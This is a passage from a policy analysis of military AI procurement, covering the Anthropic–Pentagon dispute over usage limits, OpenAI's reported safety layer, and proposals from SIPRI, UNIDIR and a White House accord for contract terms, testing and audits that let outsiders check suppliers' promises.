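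If the appeals ruling stands, it will discourage some of the few checks suppliers have. A model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse them even on a network the supplier can't see, but that training can now get the supplier excluded. The lawyers at National Law Review think the same reasoning could cover a company that can cut off access for non-payment or send software updates. A supplier that wants to keep the Pentagon's business has a reason to put its limits only in the contract, where it can't enforce them.

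Seventeen former national security officials raised a similar concern in a brief supporting a rehearing. They argued that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

### Who should set the limits

Anthropic made a different argument for each limit. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said that both limits reflected Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

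The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that if the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses, the armed forces can't be sure what the system will do when they need it.

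This is a good argument against a supplier that interprets its limits during an operation, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides sign before the purchase. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government that finds a model unsuitable can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Elected leaders would then still decide how the army fights, but with another company's model. The government would have a stronger case if every leading supplier insisted on the same limits, but Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns.

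Outsiders also have more to check under a specific limit than under "all lawful uses". No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so an attack that no person approved might be lawful. Evidence of such an attack would show a breach of Anthropic's limit, but not necessarily of an "all lawful uses" contract.

Testing could settle part of the disagreement. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and the cloud companies that host it already try it on prompts that imitate real tasks. They could also run it through simulated autonomous missions and compare its failure rate with a figure agreed in advance. The result would show whether Amodei was right about that version of Claude, though it wouldn't settle who should have the final say. Testing can't resolve the surveillance question in the same way, because Anthropic's objection there is partly about what the law should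 allow.

### OpenAI's "safety layer"

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic. The Information, a news site, published what it described as an internal memo by Amodei from 27 February. He wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater", and that much of what they said about it was lies. He was writing about a competitor that stood to gain from his company's exclusion, so his verdict is weak evidence of what the layer does.

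A safety layer is usually software that screens what goes into a model and what comes out. If OpenAI ran the layer on its own servers, it could see what was blocked and respond. If the Pentagon ran the layer on a closed network, it might do no more than Claude Gov's risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know who can change the layer's settings, whether the Pentagon may switch it off, and whether OpenAI would find out if either happened.

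Hegseth's order of 9 January requires every AI contract to allow any lawful use. A layer that blocks only unlawful requests is consistent with the order but adds no limit beyond the law. A layer that also blocks some lawful requests seems to conflict with the order, unless the Pentagon can override it. An outsider can't judge the safeguard without reading the contract clause that determines whether the layer or the lawful-use requirement prevails.

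### Checking what a company promises

Outsiders checking a company's own promises usually start with its published usage policy, but that policy may not show the limits that apply to military customers. By January 2026, the version of Anthropic's usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted contained fewer restrictions than the commercial version. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.

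The lawsuit revealed much of this. Anthropic's executives described their systems in formal declarations, and the government put its entire administrative record, including the emails between Michael and Amodei, on the court's public docket. Each side had an interest in exposing the other's false statements, which makes the facts they agreed on unusually good evidence. But outsiders can't rely on lawsuits for such evidence, because a supplier and customer who quietly agreed to ignore a limit wouldn't sue each other.

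Without waiting for a dispute, a supplier could publish, for each military customer, which limits the contract contains, who can waive them, where the model runs and what the company can see. For Claude Gov, Anthropic would have to say that it can't tell whether the Pentagon complies. That would be embarrassing, but it would stop readers from mistaking a contract term for a working safeguard. The customer would have to agree to the publication, and some deployments may be too secret to mention.

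### From principles to contract terms

A military buyer can demand evidence from its suppliers that outsiders can't. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states should use this power to keep their promises on military AI. An army writes "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before it invites bids, and Goussac and Boulanin want it to consider the principles behind those promises at that stage, because changing a finished system costs more. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures.

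They also recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test procedures. The table gives an example for the launcher-hunting drone, with invented figures.

| Principle | Contract term | Proof the army can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, in daylight over farmland | A test on pictures the supplier has not seen |
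| Bias mitigation | No listed type of vehicle, such as milk lorries or school buses, has more than twice the average rate of wrong flags | Results for each type |
| Traceability | The drone records the software version, the recommendation and the operator's decision for every attack | Logs the army can read without the supplier's software |
| Governability | The drone breaks off an attack within two seconds of a stop command | Timed drills under jamming, on drones the army picks from the production line |
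| Accountability | A named engineer approves each release, and the supplier reports failures within 72 hours | Signed release records and failure reports |

Terms like these give a definite meaning to words such as "appropriate" in the Political Declaration. The army can also refuse delivery or withhold payment if the supplier misses a figure.

The army still has to choose the test carefully. Suppose it accepts a classifier only after 3,000 independent trials without a wrong flag, the number needed to support the reliability term in the table. A classifier three times as good as the contract requires, averaging one wrong flag in 3,000 trials, would pass only 37 per cent of the time. Suppliers might decline to bid or raise their prices to cover the risk of failing. The army could instead run 10,000 trials and allow up to four wrong flags. The better classifier would then pass about 76 per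 cent of the time, while one that only just missed the required rate would pass only about 3 per cent of the time.

Goussac and Boulanin list several obstacles. Buyers may lack the technical knowledge to question a supplier's claims, companies want to protect commercial secrets, and AI systems keep changing after delivery. The two call for states to maintain their own capacity to test what suppliers claim, but many armed forces are under pressure to buy AI faster. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office show how a buyer can write stricter terms and lose the staff needed to enforce them. Goussac and Boulanin also find it difficult to establish how states apply their principles in practice while speeding up their purchases.

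A contract doesn't give a rival state any right to the evidence. But if the army publishes the required figures, outsiders can use them like the entries in a declaration, even if the army keeps the results secret.

The Pentagon can also use its buying power to remove limits, as Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause does by removing suppliers' restrictions from its contracts. Under the clause, the Pentagon can still demand a low error rate or a working stop command, so it could buy a very reliable system and give the supplier no say over its use.

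### Voluntary rules for industry

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for suppliers. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is meant to cover companies' decisions about design, data, testing and support after delivery. It would give companies a common baseline and show governments what responsible procurement looks like.

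UNIDIR launched the framework at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, but the drafting seems to have only begun then. In its account of the summit, UNIDIR (2026) was still looking for collaborators to help develop the framework. On 28 October, Khotcholava (2026) was still arguing in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that states need such a framework. It is unclear whether UNIDIR has completed a final text.

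The named contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and others have chosen to remain anonymous. Contributing implies no endorsement and creates no binding commitment, so outsiders can't treat a company's participation as a promise. They could check a company's claims if it publicly adopted the finished guidelines and reported which of its military products met them.

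The voluntary White House accord goes further in one respect, by including an external auditor. It also covers internal controls and a board committee. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press.

Such an auditor could help outsiders check a company's conduct, for example whether it ran the tests it claims for a military model. For classified work, the auditor would need a security clearance and the customer's permission. If the supplier has no records of how the Pentagon uses the model, as is the case with Claude Gov, the auditor would have to examine the Pentagon's logs and networks, and only the government can grant access to those.
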